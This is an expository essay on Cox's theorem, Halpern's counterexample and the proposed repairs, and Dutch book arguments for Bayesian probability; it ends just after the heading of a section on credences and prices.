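# Cox's theorem, Halpern's counterexample, and the Dutch book and accuracy arguments for Bayesian reasoning

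## Cox's theorem and Jaynes's argument for probability

Bayesianism is a theory of rational belief. Bayesians hold that belief comes in degrees, that the degrees should obey the laws of probability, and that a person who learns something new should revise them by Bayes' rule. Philosophers call a person's degree of belief in a proposition a *credence* and usually write it as a number from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true).

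Under the probability axioms, no probability is negative, and a proposition that must be true has probability 1. If A and B cannot both be true, the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B. The conditional probability of A given E, written p(A|E), is p(A and E) divided by p(E), provided p(E) is not zero. *Probabilism* is the claim that a person's rational credences at any one moment obey these axioms. *Conditionalization* is a separate rule for updating credences. When a person learns E, their new credence in A should equal their old credence in A given E.

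Suppose someone waiting for a parcel has a credence of 0.3 that it has left the depot. The tracking page will show "in transit" with probability 0.9 if the parcel has left, and by mistake with probability 0.2 if it has not. The probability of seeing "in transit" is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, of which 0.27 comes from the case in which the parcel has left. A Bayesian who sees "in transit" therefore raises their credence that the parcel has left from 0.3 to the conditional probability, 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66.

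On the frequentist view, long the orthodox one in statistics, a probability is the long-run frequency of a repeatable event, and the departure of one particular parcel is not repeatable. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, raises the worry that rules for relative frequencies do not obviously apply to degrees of plausibility. Three arguments try to show that they should. The Dutch book argument is that bettors whose credences break the laws of probability face sure losses, and the accuracy argument is that such credences are needlessly far from the truth. Cox's theorem starts from logic and involves neither bets nor distance from the truth.

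### Jaynes's robot

Cox (1946), in *Probability, Frequency, and Reasonable Expectation*, set out to derive the rules of probability from a few requirements on reasoning, without appealing to repeated trials. Cox, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, returned to the subject in *The Algebra of Probable Inference* (1961). Another physicist, E. T. Jaynes, built a philosophy of statistics on the result. Jaynes (1995), in *Probability Theory*, asks the reader to design a robot that reasons about propositions when its information is incomplete. The robot assigns each proposition a *plausibility*, a measure of how credible the proposition is given some information. Plausibilities are not assumed at the outset to be probabilities. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, writes Bel(A|C) for the plausibility of A given C.

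The robot has to satisfy three desiderata. Jaynes prefers that word to "axioms" because the desiderata are goals rather than claims that something is true.

1. Plausibilities are real numbers, and a greater plausibility gets a greater number.
2. The robot's reasoning agrees qualitatively with common sense. If new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, then "A and B" cannot become less plausible, and not-A must. Tiny changes in one plausibility produce only tiny changes in the others.
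3. The robot is consistent. If it can reach a conclusion in more than one way, every way gives the same result. It ignores none of its relevant evidence, and it assigns the same plausibilities in equivalent states of knowledge.

These are too loose to calculate with. Two more definite assumptions, which Jaynes presents as consequences of the desiderata, carry the proof:

Bel(not-A | C) = S(Bel(A | C))

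Bel(A and B | C) = F(Bel(A | B and C), Bel(B | C))

In words, the plausibility of not-A depends only on the plausibility of A, through some function S. The plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, through some function F. Ordinary probability satisfies these assumptions with S(x) = 1 − x and F(x, y) = xy, but they require only that some such functions exist.

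F needs more than the separate plausibilities of A and B, as an example from Jaynes shows. It is quite plausible that the next person you meet has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that the person has a brown right eye, but extremely implausible that both are true. Blue eyes and black hair might have the same two plausibilities, yet a person could easily have both. A rule that used only the separate plausibilities would give the same result in both cases. F could in principle take any two or more of four plausibilities (those of A, of B, and of each given the other), which makes eleven possible sets of inputs. Jaynes reports that Myron Tribus, an engineer, worked through all eleven in 1969 and ruled out all but two, the one above and the same one with A and B exchanged.

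### From nested events to the product and sum rules

Suppose event U1 contains U2, which contains U3, which contains U4. For a card drawn from a full deck, these could be any card, a red card, a heart, and a heart that is a jack, queen or king. Let x be the plausibility of U4 given U3, y that of U3 given U2, and z that of U2 given U1. The robot has to find the plausibility of U4 given U1.

It can combine x and y first. That gives F(x, y) for U4 given U2, and bringing in z gives F(F(x, y), z). Or it can combine y and z first, which gives F(y, z) for U3 given U1, and then bring in x to get F(x, F(y, z)). Consistency allows only one answer, so

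F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z).

Mathematicians call this property *associativity*. With the cards and ordinary multiplication, both routes give 3/52. The argument covers only those triples x, y, z that come from some chain of nested events. Halpern used this gap to construct a counterexample in 1999. Later versions of the theorem close it with extra assumptions, usually a density condition on the available plausibilities.

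Multiplication is not the only associative operation. Addition is associative, and so is taking the smaller of two numbers. Cox showed, however, that every smooth and increasing solution is multiplication on some other scale. Write F1 and F2 for the rates at which F changes with its first and second inputs, and G for the ratio F2/F1. Differentiating the associativity equation with respect to x and to y, and dividing one result by the other, gives

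G(x, F(y, z)) × F1(y, z) = G(x, y).

There is no z on the right, so z must drop out on the left as well. A little more calculus shows that the product G(x, y) × G(y, z) cannot depend on y, and the only functions with that property have the form G(x, y) = r × H(x)/H(y), for some constant r and some function H. Integrating 1/H and taking the exponential then produces a new scale, w, on which w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y)^r. Substituting this back into the associativity equation forces r to be 1. What remains is the product rule:

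w(A and B | C) = w(A | B and C) × w(B | C).

Jaynes follows Cox in assuming that F is differentiable. The mathematician János Aczél reached the same solution without that assumption, in an eleven-page proof.

The product rule fixes the ends of the scale. If C already guarantees A, then "A and B" is exactly as plausible as B, so w(B|C) = w(A|C) × w(B|C) whatever the value for B, and certainty must be 1. Similar reasoning puts impossibility at 0. (It could also sit at infinity, but then 1/w serves just as well.)

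Negation comes next, with S now acting on the rescaled values. The robot can compute w(A and B | C) as w(A|C) × S(w(not-B | A and C)), and it can do the same with A and B exchanged. The results must agree. In the case where not-B implies A, with x and y for the values of A and B, agreement comes down to

x × S(S(y)/x) = y × S(S(x)/y).

Setting y to 1 gives S(S(x)) = x, so negating twice restores the original value. The whole equation has only the solutions S(x) = (1 − x^m)^(1/m), where m is a positive number. It follows that w^m for a proposition and w^m for its negation add up to 1. Now let p stand for w^m. Raising everything to a power leaves the product rule intact, so p obeys both rules:

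p(A and B | C) = p(A | B and C) × p(B | C)

p(A | C) + p(not-A | C) = 1

Applying the product and sum rules repeatedly gives p(A or B | C) = p(A|C) + p(B|C) − p(A and B | C). When A and B are mutually exclusive, the last term is zero, so additivity, which textbooks take as an axiom, follows as a theorem.

Jaynes calls the result extended logic. Deduction is a limiting case. If A implies B and A is certain, then B is certain. The rules also cover reasoning that deduction cannot. The 2003 edition of *Probability Theory* opens with a policeman who sees a masked man crawl out of the broken window of a jewelry store with a bag of jewelry. The man's guilt does not follow logically, because he might be the owner, back from a masquerade party without his key. But by the product rule, the probability of guilt given the behavior is the earlier probability of guilt multiplied by p(behavior | guilt)/p(behavior).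 That ratio can be large only when the behavior is otherwise very improbable, as it is here, so the policeman is right to be so sure of the man's guilt.

### Isomorphism and uniqueness

Cox concludes that plausibilities are *isomorphic* to probability. As Halpern defines this, there is a continuous one-to-one relabelling that turns Bel into a probability, with the relabelled conditional values obeying the product rule. The robot's original plausibilities need not be probabilities themselves. For example, a robot could store the square of every probability. It would give heads and tails on a fair coin 0.25 each, which do not add up to 1. It would still meet all the requirements, and taking square roots would turn its numbers into ordinary probabilities. Jaynes compares choosing p to choosing the Kelvin scale in thermodynamics, which is no more correct than other temperature scales but gives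 the laws their simplest form.

Jaynes goes much further. In the preface he calls the rules of probability "the unique consistent rules for conducting inference" of any kind. He says that he does not claim to have proved them consistent. He claims that any other rules that use real numbers and differ in content will lead to an inconsistency or violate another of the desiderata. He also restricts the theorem to finite sets of propositions and admits infinite sets only as limits of finite ones. He points out that the probability that an integer is even can take any value between 0 and 1, depending on how one builds up the set of integers. Terenin and Draper (2015) note in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* that, as a result, his version yields all of Kolmogorov's standard axioms except countable additivity, the extension of the addition law to infinite lists of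 events.

Scientists still make the uniqueness claim. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, write that under "certain natural assumptions" Cox proved probability to be "the unique and only consistent extension of logic to partial truths", up to a constant exponent. They list three assumptions: real-valued belief, agreement with classical logic under certainty, and identical results from equivalent paths of inference. They do not list the function F. Whether the claim holds depends on how natural the full set of premises is.

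### One number and two functions

Halpern notes that if plausibilities are real numbers, any two propositions must be comparable in plausibility, because any two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. A person may have no view on whether life on Mars is more or less likely than a wet summer in 2090, yet not think the two equally likely. The first desideratum rules out that state of mind.

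Glenn Shafer, who developed the theory of belief functions, objects that one number leaves out too much. A degree of belief in A does not show how far one doubts A, so he uses two numbers, the belief in A and the belief in not-A. Both can be low when there is little evidence. Shafer's example, which Van Horn quotes, is whether there are living beings in orbit around Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about this might give "life" and "no life" 1/2 each. But the same person could equally divide the possibilities into life, planets without life, and no planets, and give each 1/3. Under Shafer's theory, one can commit all one's belief to the whole set of possibilities and none to its members, so the belief in life does not depend on how the set is divided.

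Van Horn replies that the two divisions express different information, because the finer one includes the knowledge that life needs planets. This removes the contradiction, but it is less help to someone who has always known that life needs planets and still wants to know which number to use. Van Horn concedes that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance and no agreement among them. He also defends using one number on practical grounds, because it is the simplest option and works with the familiar rule of maximizing expected utility. Jaynes argues that a robot's brain must store plausibilities as some physical quantity, which practically forces its designer to use real numbers. But a machine can store two numbers as easily as one. Jaynes is more convincing when he says he is not claiming that human minds contain such numbers. He asks only whether a consistent one-number system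 is possible, though showing that it is would not rule out other systems.

The dispute extends to S. In Shafer's theory, a person without evidence has belief 0 in A and 0 in not-A, while a person who has seen A refuted has belief 0 in A and 1 in not-A. S would have to map 0 to both 0 and 1, so no such function exists. Terenin and Draper defend S on the ground that each proposition has exactly one negation, but this fact does not imply that two equally plausible propositions have equally plausible negations, as S requires. Van Horn acknowledges that the case for S depends on representing plausibility by a single number.

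Shafer also rejects F. The comparison of eyes and hair shows which inputs F should have if it exists, but not whether it exists. The argument also depends on F's shape. Halpern cites an example from Didier Dubois and Henri Prade in which S(x) = 1 − x and F picks the smaller of its two inputs. Both functional assumptions hold, but the system is not isomorphic to probability. The requirement that F be strictly increasing excludes this system. Suppose A given B has plausibility 0.5, and the plausibility of B rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Under the "smaller of the two" rule, the plausibility of "A and B" stays at 0.5. Jaynes would call that a failure of common sense, since B has become much more plausible. Most people would probably agree, but this is a judgment about good reasoning that goes beyond consistency.

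Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, avoids much of this by proving a uniqueness theorem that does not assume F, S, or that plausibilities are real numbers or all comparable. He requires that plausibility stay the same when one substitutes logically equivalent formulas, defines a new symbol or adds irrelevant information. He also requires that A be strictly less plausible than B if A implies B but B does not imply A. These requirements lead to the rules of probability and also determine its values. The probability of A given a premise is the fraction of the cases allowed by the premise in which A is true. But if the premise records only that the first hundred ravens were black, the next raven is black in exactly half of the remaining cases, so the hundred observations do not change the probability that it is black. Any link between ravens has to be added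 to the premise as another proposition, and Van Horn leaves open whether all background knowledge can take that form.

### Which logic the theorem extends

Cox's proof assumes that every proposition is either true or false. Colyvan (2004), in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem*, concludes that, because of this assumption, the theorem does not support the thesis that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. In intuitionistic logic, for example, a statement counts as true only if there is a proof of it. "A or not-A" is then no longer a law, and not-not-A does not entail A, so the step S(S(x)) = x is no longer justified.

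Jaynes was content with two-valued logic. He invited critics to produce a useful scientific result that it could not deliver, and he conjectured that any many-valued logic is either equivalent to a two-valued logic on a larger set of propositions or inconsistent. Van Horn's defense is more modest. He separates degrees of plausibility from degrees of truth: "Jim is over six feet tall" is true or false even if nobody has measured him, whereas "Jim is tall" may be only somewhat true. His theory covers statements of the first sort, and he suggests replacing a vague one with a definite one such as "Mary said that Jim is tall". This is sensible, and it covers most of what scientists need. It also makes the theorem one about true-or-false propositions, which is narrower than inference of any kind. (The phrase "partial truths" in Ranftl and colleagues blurs exactly this distinction.)

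In *Probability theory does not extend logic*, published on Meaningness, David Chapman complains that "logic" normally means predicate calculus, which can express "for all" and "there is" and can describe relations among objects. Cox's theorem extends only propositional calculus, which does not represent the internal structure of basic propositions. In that system, "all men are mortal", "Socrates is a man" and "Socrates is mortal" are three unrelated symbols, and the syllogism is not valid. Jaynes had already dismissed this objection, arguing that quantifiers abbreviate plain English phrases, so one can simply write the English. The person who writes the sentences must then supply the connections between them. *Probability Does Extend Logic*, a reply to Chapman, finds no logical conclusion that probability cannot reach and treats most of the complaint as one about notation.

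The Jaynesians have a good answer for finite domains. If there are only a hundred men, "all men are mortal" is the same as a hundred statements joined by "and", which propositional calculus can handle. The translation fails over an infinite domain, so the policy of starting from finite sets supports the claim but also limits it. Chapman suspects that Cox was right in practice, since he knows of few if any successful applications of the rival systems.

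### Starting points and changes over time

Even if every premise is sound, the product and sum rules only relate probabilities to one another, so a calculation needs some initial probabilities. Jaynes derives the simplest ones by requiring that equivalent states of knowledge be assigned the same probabilities. If the information favors none of n mutually exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true, swapping their labels leaves the problem unchanged, so each must have probability 1/n. For example, if an urn holds ten similar balls and three are black, the probability of drawing a black one is 3/10. For richer information, he adds the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the most evenly spread distribution that fits the known constraints. Both principles go beyond the product and sum rules, and Jaynes describes the general task of turning information into probabilities as open-ended.

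The choice of starting probabilities can greatly change the conclusion, even when the calculations obey the product and sum rules. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) works through Laplace's sunrise problem as an example. With a uniform distribution over the unknown frequency of sunrises, the probability of another sunrise after n in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), but the probability that the sun will rise forever is still zero. Harold Jeffreys instead put half of the starting probability on the hypothesis that the sun always rises, which gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.99 after 98 sunrises.

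The theorem also does not establish conditionalization, although Costa, following Jaynes, describes Bayes's theorem as a consistency condition that constrains the updating of beliefs. Cox's argument connects the plausibility of A given C with the plausibility of A given both B and C, and the robot can hold both values before it learns anything. Jaynes's robot conditionalizes by design, because it always reports the value that fits all its evidence. For a person, conditionalizing is a further requirement. Someone waiting for the parcel may have a credence of 0.3 that it has left and of 0.66 that it has left given the words "in transit", then see those words and settle on 0.5. This person's credences can satisfy every rule that Cox derived both before and after the change.

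## Halpern's counterexample and the repaired theorems

The nested-event argument proves the associativity equation, F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z), only when x, y and z are the plausibilities in some chain of events, and a finite domain has finitely many such chains. For example, one throw of two fair dice has 36 outcomes, and no event has a probability strictly between 0 and 1/36. But the next step of the proof differentiates the equation, which requires the equation to hold over a whole range of numbers.

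The logician Jeff Paris drew attention to the problem in 1994 and remarked that, once someone fills in all the details, "some of the attractiveness of the original is lost". Terenin and Draper, who work within Jaynes's framework, call Jaynes's proof incorrect as written. But a theorem can be true even if its proof has a gap, so refuting Cox's theorem required finding plausibilities that meet his requirements but are not isomorphic to probability.

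In the older example from Dubois and Prade, F returns the smaller of its two inputs. This F is associative, but it is not differentiable where the inputs are equal. Cox required F to have continuous second derivatives, so the example does not refute his theorem. Halpern (2011), in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (first published in 1999), constructed an example in which F is smooth but not associative.

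### The twelve-point example

The domain has twelve weighted points, w1 to w12, in four groups of three. Normally, the plausibility of V given U is the weight of the part of V inside U divided by the weight of U, as in ordinary probability. Halpern's only change is to move a tiny amount of weight, δ × 10^18, from w10 to w11 whenever U contains all of the last three points. The plausibilities within each group are then as follows.

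| Points | Weights | First point, given the first two | First two, given all three | First point, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1, w2, w3 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| w4, w5, w6 | (5, 6, 8) × 10^4 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| w7, w8, w9 | (3, 8, 8) × 10^8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| w10, w11, w12 | (3, 2, 14) × 10^18 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must map the values in the third and fourth columns to the value in the fifth. Let x = 3/5, y = 5/11 and z = 11/19. The second row gives F(y, z) = 5/19, so F(x, F(y, z)) is F(3/5, 5/19), which is (3 − δ)/19 by the last row. The first row gives F(x, y) = 3/11, so F(F(x, y), z) is F(3/11, 11/19), which is 3/19 by the third row. The two results differ by δ/19, so F is not associative. This does not contradict the nested-event argument, because no chain of four events in the domain has the plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19.

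Halpern still has to show that a well-behaved F exists. The domain yields finitely many plausibilities, so he can choose δ small enough that it never reverses the order of two unequal ones. (With these weights, δ has to be below 10^-18.) He then checks that chains with the same two inputs always have the same output, and that larger inputs give larger outputs. This gives a finite table of values for F. An infinitely differentiable function passes through all of them and is strictly increasing wherever its inputs are positive. For negation, S(x) = 1 − x works.

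No one-to-one relabelling of these plausibilities makes them obey the product rule. If some relabelling g did, we could define F(x, y) as the value whose label is g(x) × g(y). This F would be associative because multiplication is, but the table has already ruled out an associative F.

For any fixed condition, the plausibilities behave perfectly well. They are never negative, those of separate events add up, and the total is 1. The trouble appears when the condition changes. Given the last three points, the pair {w10, w11} has plausibility 5/19. Given the pair, w10 has plausibility 3/5. The product is 3/19, but the plausibility of w10 given all three points is (3 − δ)/19, so the product rule fails. (A bookmaker could exploit this, but Cox wanted an argument that did not depend on bets.)

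Additivity still holds in the example, so it also defeats a 1949 proof by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who assumed additivity and then similarly inferred that what holds for the values that occur holds for all values. The example also refutes part of a 1973 theorem by Terrence Fine. The ordering of Halpern's plausibilities satisfies Fine's axioms, but, contrary to the theorem, no numbers that agree with the ordering have an associative F.

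### What Cox had assumed

Halpern wrote in his paper that Cox, like later authors, had seen no need to check whether the equation held for all values. Paul Snow, responding in 1998 to an earlier conference version, pointed out that Cox had seen the need. At one point in the 1946 paper, Cox simply assumes that F is associative for all x, y and z. In the addendum, Halpern concedes the point and calls the mistake "a glaring inaccuracy", but argues that Cox's assumption makes the theorem's problem worse.

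A smooth, associative F has to be multiplication on some other scale, so assuming associativity outright means assuming most of the product rule. The nested-event argument was attractive because it gave a reason for associativity instead of assuming it.

Nor is associativity enough. To derive the sum rule, Cox also needs two equations for S to hold for all values. One says that negating twice restores the original value. The other is more complicated:

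y × S(x/y) = S(x) × S(S(y)/S(x)).

Here too, reasoning about events supports the equations only for values that occur, and Cox assumes they hold for other values. Halpern accepts that the theorem then holds even on a finite domain, but he finds it hard to see the second equation as a natural requirement and notes that Snow never mentions it. Assuming S(x) = 1 − x, as Cox did in a later paper, avoids both equations but assumes much of the sum rule. So Snow rescues Cox's proof, but the claim that the proof needs only a few common-sense assumptions is weaker than before.

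Halpern concludes that all this implies "not much" about the use of probability, and adds that there are many other justifications for using it. Halpern also conjectures that any system meeting Cox's assumptions is in some sense close to a system that is isomorphic to probability. The counterexample is certainly close to such a system, because δ is so small.

### Finding the missing chain

Halpern's F works as a counterexample because no chain of events has the plausibilities 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19. The main repairs all provide such a chain, or one arbitrarily close to it, but they differ in where the chain comes from.

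Paris puts a density condition on the domain itself. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, and any margin of error, the domain must contain nested events U1, U2, U3 and U4 whose successive plausibilities come within that margin of the three numbers. If F is continuous, an equation that holds for triples arbitrarily close to every triple must hold everywhere. With the other usual assumptions, the theorem follows, and Halpern, in his addendum, calls Paris's proof the only correct and rigorous one he knows. But the condition, which Paris himself did not find very appealing, requires an infinite domain, so the theorem does not apply to the two dice.

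Another approach is to enlarge the domain. Someone reasoning about dice can also consider an endless series of unrelated coin tosses, which provide as many further events as the proof needs. The statistician Leonard Savage made a similar move in a theory of rational preference. However, one must also assume that the plausibilities extend to the new events in a way that satisfies the density condition and all the other requirements. Halpern's plausibilities have no such extension, so someone defending them could decline to extend them on the ground that the coins were never part of the problem.

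The density condition is harder to reject if plausibilities mean the same thing in every problem. Suppose a hat contains 19 tickets, of which 11 are red, 5 of the red ones have a star, and 3 of those 5 also have a circle. If plausibilities are the corresponding fractions, they are 11/19 for red, 5/11 for a star given red, and 3/5 for a circle given red and a star. This is the chain missing from Halpern's twelve-point domain, so an agent who uses the same F for the hat and the twelve points cannot use Halpern's F. In the addendum's version of this repair, F and S are the same across a family of domains. Each domain can be finite, and the density condition has to hold only for the family as a whole.

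Van Horn defended this kind of universality in 2003, and in the 2017 paper he objects that Halpern's example presumes a different plausibility function for every problem. Logic has only one consequence relation, and whatever is special about a problem goes into the premises. Van Horn thinks plausible reasoning should work the same way. Halpern calls the shared scale perhaps the most reasonable of the extra assumptions and finds it implicit in Jaynes. The shared scale is the most convincing of these repairs, because if 3/5 stands for the same strength of belief in two problems, it would be odd for the rule that combines it with other beliefs to differ between them. But this is a substantive view about what plausibilities are, and it does not follow from consistency within a single problem.

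Terenin and Draper get the chain by repetition. Their axiom says that anyone who can reason about an event can also reason about what would happen if it were repeated, with F combining the plausibilities of the separate runs. Three copies of Halpern's domain are then enough:

1. Start by assuming that the first copy's point is in {w1, w2}, the second's is in {w4, w5}, and the third's is in {w4, w5, w6}.
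2. Add that the third copy's point is in {w4, w5}, which has plausibility 11/19.
3. Add that the second copy's point is w4, which has plausibility 5/11.
4. Add that the first copy's point is w1, which has plausibility 3/5.

This version covers the dice. Terenin and Draper also assume that the plausibilities of a growing sequence of events approach the plausibility of its limit. This gives them countable additivity, which Jaynes's version lacks. The drawback of the repetition axiom is that it treats the runs as independent and, since one can repeat an event without end, makes finite domains behave, in their words, "in a way analogous with infinite sets".

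In *What is the plausibility of probability?*, Arnborg and Sjödin (2015) make a weaker assumption, which they call refinability. Under it, any plausibility that already occurs somewhere in a model can also belong to a new subcase of any other possible event. For example, {w4, w5} has plausibility 11/19 within its group. Because 5/11 and 3/5 also occur in the model, one can add a subcase of {w4, w5} with plausibility 5/11, and give that subcase its own subcase with plausibility 3/5. Arnborg and Sjödin argue that the reasoning that produced a value for one event could also apply elsewhere, and that a model that can't accommodate this was already defective. For models with finitely many plausibility values, refinability and their other assumptions lead to Cox's conclusion. For models with infinitely many, they do not, and Arnborg and Sjödin accept a wider theory in which some probabilities are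 infinitesimal.

These repairs offer little to someone who cares only about one finite domain. Nir Friedman, a computer scientist, conjectured that Cox's result holds in a finite domain if essentially all conditional plausibilities are different, but this condition would exclude a fair die. Halpern knows of no version of the theorem that allows a scale with finitely many grades, such as five from "impossible" to "certain".

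### Counting cases

Van Horn's 2017 theorem does not require the density condition, the function F or real-valued plausibilities. It concerns the plausibility of one formula, the query, given another, the premise. This plausibility must stay the same when either formula is replaced by a logically equivalent one (requirement R1), when a definition of a new symbol is added to the premise (R2), and when the premise is extended with a formula that shares no symbols with it or the query (R3). Under R4, A is strictly less plausible than B if the premise guarantees that A implies B but not that B implies A.

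If the query is A and the premise is "A or B", the premise allows three cases: both are true, only A is true, or only B is true. R2 lets us define a new symbol for each case. By R1, the premise then amounts to "exactly one of the three new symbols is true", and the query to "the first or the second is true". We can then redefine the old symbols in terms of the new ones and drop them. This leaves only the number of favorable cases, two, and the total number of cases, three.

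R3 implies that only the ratio matters, because adding an unrelated premise with ten possible cases turns two out of three into twenty out of thirty, and the plausibility must stay the same. R4 ensures that a larger ratio always means a greater plausibility. The plausibilities therefore correspond exactly to the fractions from 0 to 1, A has probability 2/3 given "A or B", and the laws of probability follow from counting cases.

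Halpern's plausibilities cannot arise here, because counts of cases always obey the product rule. But Van Horn still assumes an unlimited supply of symbols, and R4 rules out every finite scale, because a premise can link any number of statements in a chain where each implies the next but not the reverse. These requirements are simpler than the density condition, but the reasoner must still be prepared for problems of any size.

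The count also depends on how much the premise describes. In Bertrand's box paradox, one box has gold coins in both drawers, one has silver coins in both, and one has a gold coin in one drawer and a silver coin in the other. You open a drawer in one box and find gold. If you consider only that box, there seem to be two cases, and the other drawer holds gold in one of them. If you list the contents of all three boxes, there are six cases, and the other drawer holds gold in four, which gives the correct probability of 2/3.

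The most serious drawback is that, because every case counts equally, one atomic fact does not affect the probability of another unless the premise connects them, as the hundred black ravens illustrated. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had considered this uniform assignment and rejected it, because adopting it would mean "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations". He preferred a function that starts at 1/2 for a new individual having some property and approaches 1 as more individuals turn out to have it. That function violates R3, which treats facts about other individuals as irrelevant.

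Van Horn replies that Carnap left the background knowledge out of the premise. In a small version of Van Horn's construction, which includes that knowledge, the premise is that exactly one of three hypotheses is true and that each raven is in one of two hidden states. Under the first hypothesis no raven is black, under the second a raven is black only in the first state, and under the third every raven is black. Two ravens give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. The first raven is black in six of them, and both are black in five. Seeing that the first raven is black therefore raises the probability that the second is black from 1/2 to 5/6.

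So the uniform assignment does allow learning from experience, given a suitable premise. But the hidden states are a formal device that nobody has observed, and the choice of hypotheses affects the answer. Replacing the three hypotheses with a very fine range of proportions lowers the probability from 5/6 to about 2/3, which is Laplace's value. Van Horn's theorem gives a unique probability once the premise is fixed. Choosing the premise therefore plays the same role as choosing starting probabilities does for other Bayesians.

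A recent derivation for finite domains relies on similar assumptions. Surace (2026), in *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, starts with a value for each statement, possibly a complex number, and derives a scale on which the values of mutually exclusive statements add up. The derivation assumes that every domain sits inside a larger one, that the same rules apply in all domains, and that any assignment that breaks no rule is allowed. Together, these assumptions again give a shared scale and guarantee that enough values occur. Surace then obtains conditional probabilities by restricting the original values to a smaller domain and rescaling them. Halpern's example depends on beliefs that do not fit together when the condition changes, and Surace's set-up excludes them from the start.

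Readers of Jaynes on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, disagree about how much the gap matters. Some call it a technicality that adding enough random bits removes, while others complain that Jaynes hid his assumptions. The random bits are the coin tosses discussed earlier, and they close the gap only for someone who already accepts that the same F and S apply to them as to everything else. Jaynes didn't state that assumption, but Halpern observes that the policy of reaching infinite sets through limits of finite ones seems to require it.

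## Dutch book arguments

Halpern's agent breaks the product rule by a tiny amount, and a bookmaker could profit from that. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, independently used losses of this kind to argue for the rules of probability, Ramsey in a 1926 essay and de Finetti in papers of the 1930s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned the idea only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to show.

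A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable at the agent's own prices, that together lose money whatever happens. The argument has three premises:

1. A person's credence in a proposition is their fair price for a bet on it. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and would sell the same bet for 60 cents.
2. If someone's prices break the probability axioms, there is a Dutch book against them.
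3. It is irrational to have credences that leave one open to a sure loss when other credences would not.

Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in rain and also 0.6 in no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. They pay $1.20 in total and get back $1, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains.

This example uses more than the price of a single bet. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) divides the first premise into two parts, one about the price of a bet on one proposition and one about the price of a whole book of bets, and critics have attacked both.

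### The theorem and its converse

The second premise is a mathematical theorem. Its proof shows, for each axiom, how to construct bets that guarantee a loss for an agent who violates it. Consider bets that pay $1 if a proposition is true. An agent who values such a bet at minus 10 cents will pay someone 10 cents to take it, and will also owe them $1 if the proposition is true. An agent who values a bet on a certain truth at 90 cents will sell it for 90 cents, and must then pay out $1.

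In *Coherence*, Skyrms illustrates the argument for additivity with a bookmaker who prices contracts that each pay a pound of gold. A contract that pays if the horse Stewball wins costs one ounce, one that pays if Molly wins costs one ounce, and one that pays if either wins costs four. A customer buys the first two for two ounces in total and sells the bookmaker the third for four. The payouts cancel whichever horse wins, so the customer keeps two ounces. If the third contract cost less than the other two combined, the customer would profit by making the opposite trades.

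John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if an agent's prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Under the agent's own probabilities, each bet has an expected gain of zero, so any finite set of them does too, but a set that lost money in every case would have a negative expected gain.

The argument needs this result because the threat of a sure loss counts against breaking the axioms only if obeying them prevents that loss. The restriction to finite sets of bets also matters. The philosopher Vann McGee constructed an infinite series of bets that each look favorable to an agent with probabilistic credences but together guarantee a loss, provided there is no upper limit on how much the agent can value a prize.

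### A book against Halpern's agent

Halpern did not discuss bets, but a direct calculation from the numbers in the counterexample gives a Dutch book. Suppose the agent knows that the true point is one of the last three, w10, w11 or w12. Let A be the tenth point, and let B be the tenth and eleventh together. The agent's plausibilities are (3 − δ)/19 for A, 5/19 for B, and 3/5 for A given B. Treat these as prices in dollars, with the last as the price of a bet on A that the seller refunds unless B is true. The agent then accepts three trades:

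| Trade | Gain if w10 | Gain if w11 | Gain if w12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell a $1 bet on A for (3 − δ)/19 | (3 − δ)/19 − 1 | (3 − δ)/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |
| Buy a $1 bet on A for 3/5, refunded unless B | 2/5 | −3/5 | 0 |
| Buy a bet that pays 3/5 if B, for 3/19 | 3/5 − 3/19 | 3/5 − 3/19 | −3/19 |
| Total | −δ/19 | −δ/19 | −δ/19 |

The agent loses δ/19 in every case. (If all twelve points are still possible, the same trades lose very slightly less.)

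The refundable bet is essential because, for any fixed condition, Halpern's plausibilities obey the axioms, so by the converse theorem ordinary bets alone could not guarantee a loss. De Finetti showed in 1937 that a refundable bet on A is equivalent to a combination of ordinary bets, one on "A and B" and one against B. The two ways of pricing it agree only if the price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. This is the product rule, which de Finetti reached without the function F, associativity or a density condition. The betting argument therefore excludes Halpern's twelve-point example, which Cox's requirements allow unless they are repaired.

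In exchange, the argument needs strong assumptions about betting. Since δ is below 10^-18, a bookmaker would need stakes of more than $190 quadrillion to win one cent from this agent. The argument therefore has to assume either that the agent's prices hold for stakes of any size or that a sure loss is a defect however small it is.

### Credences and prices

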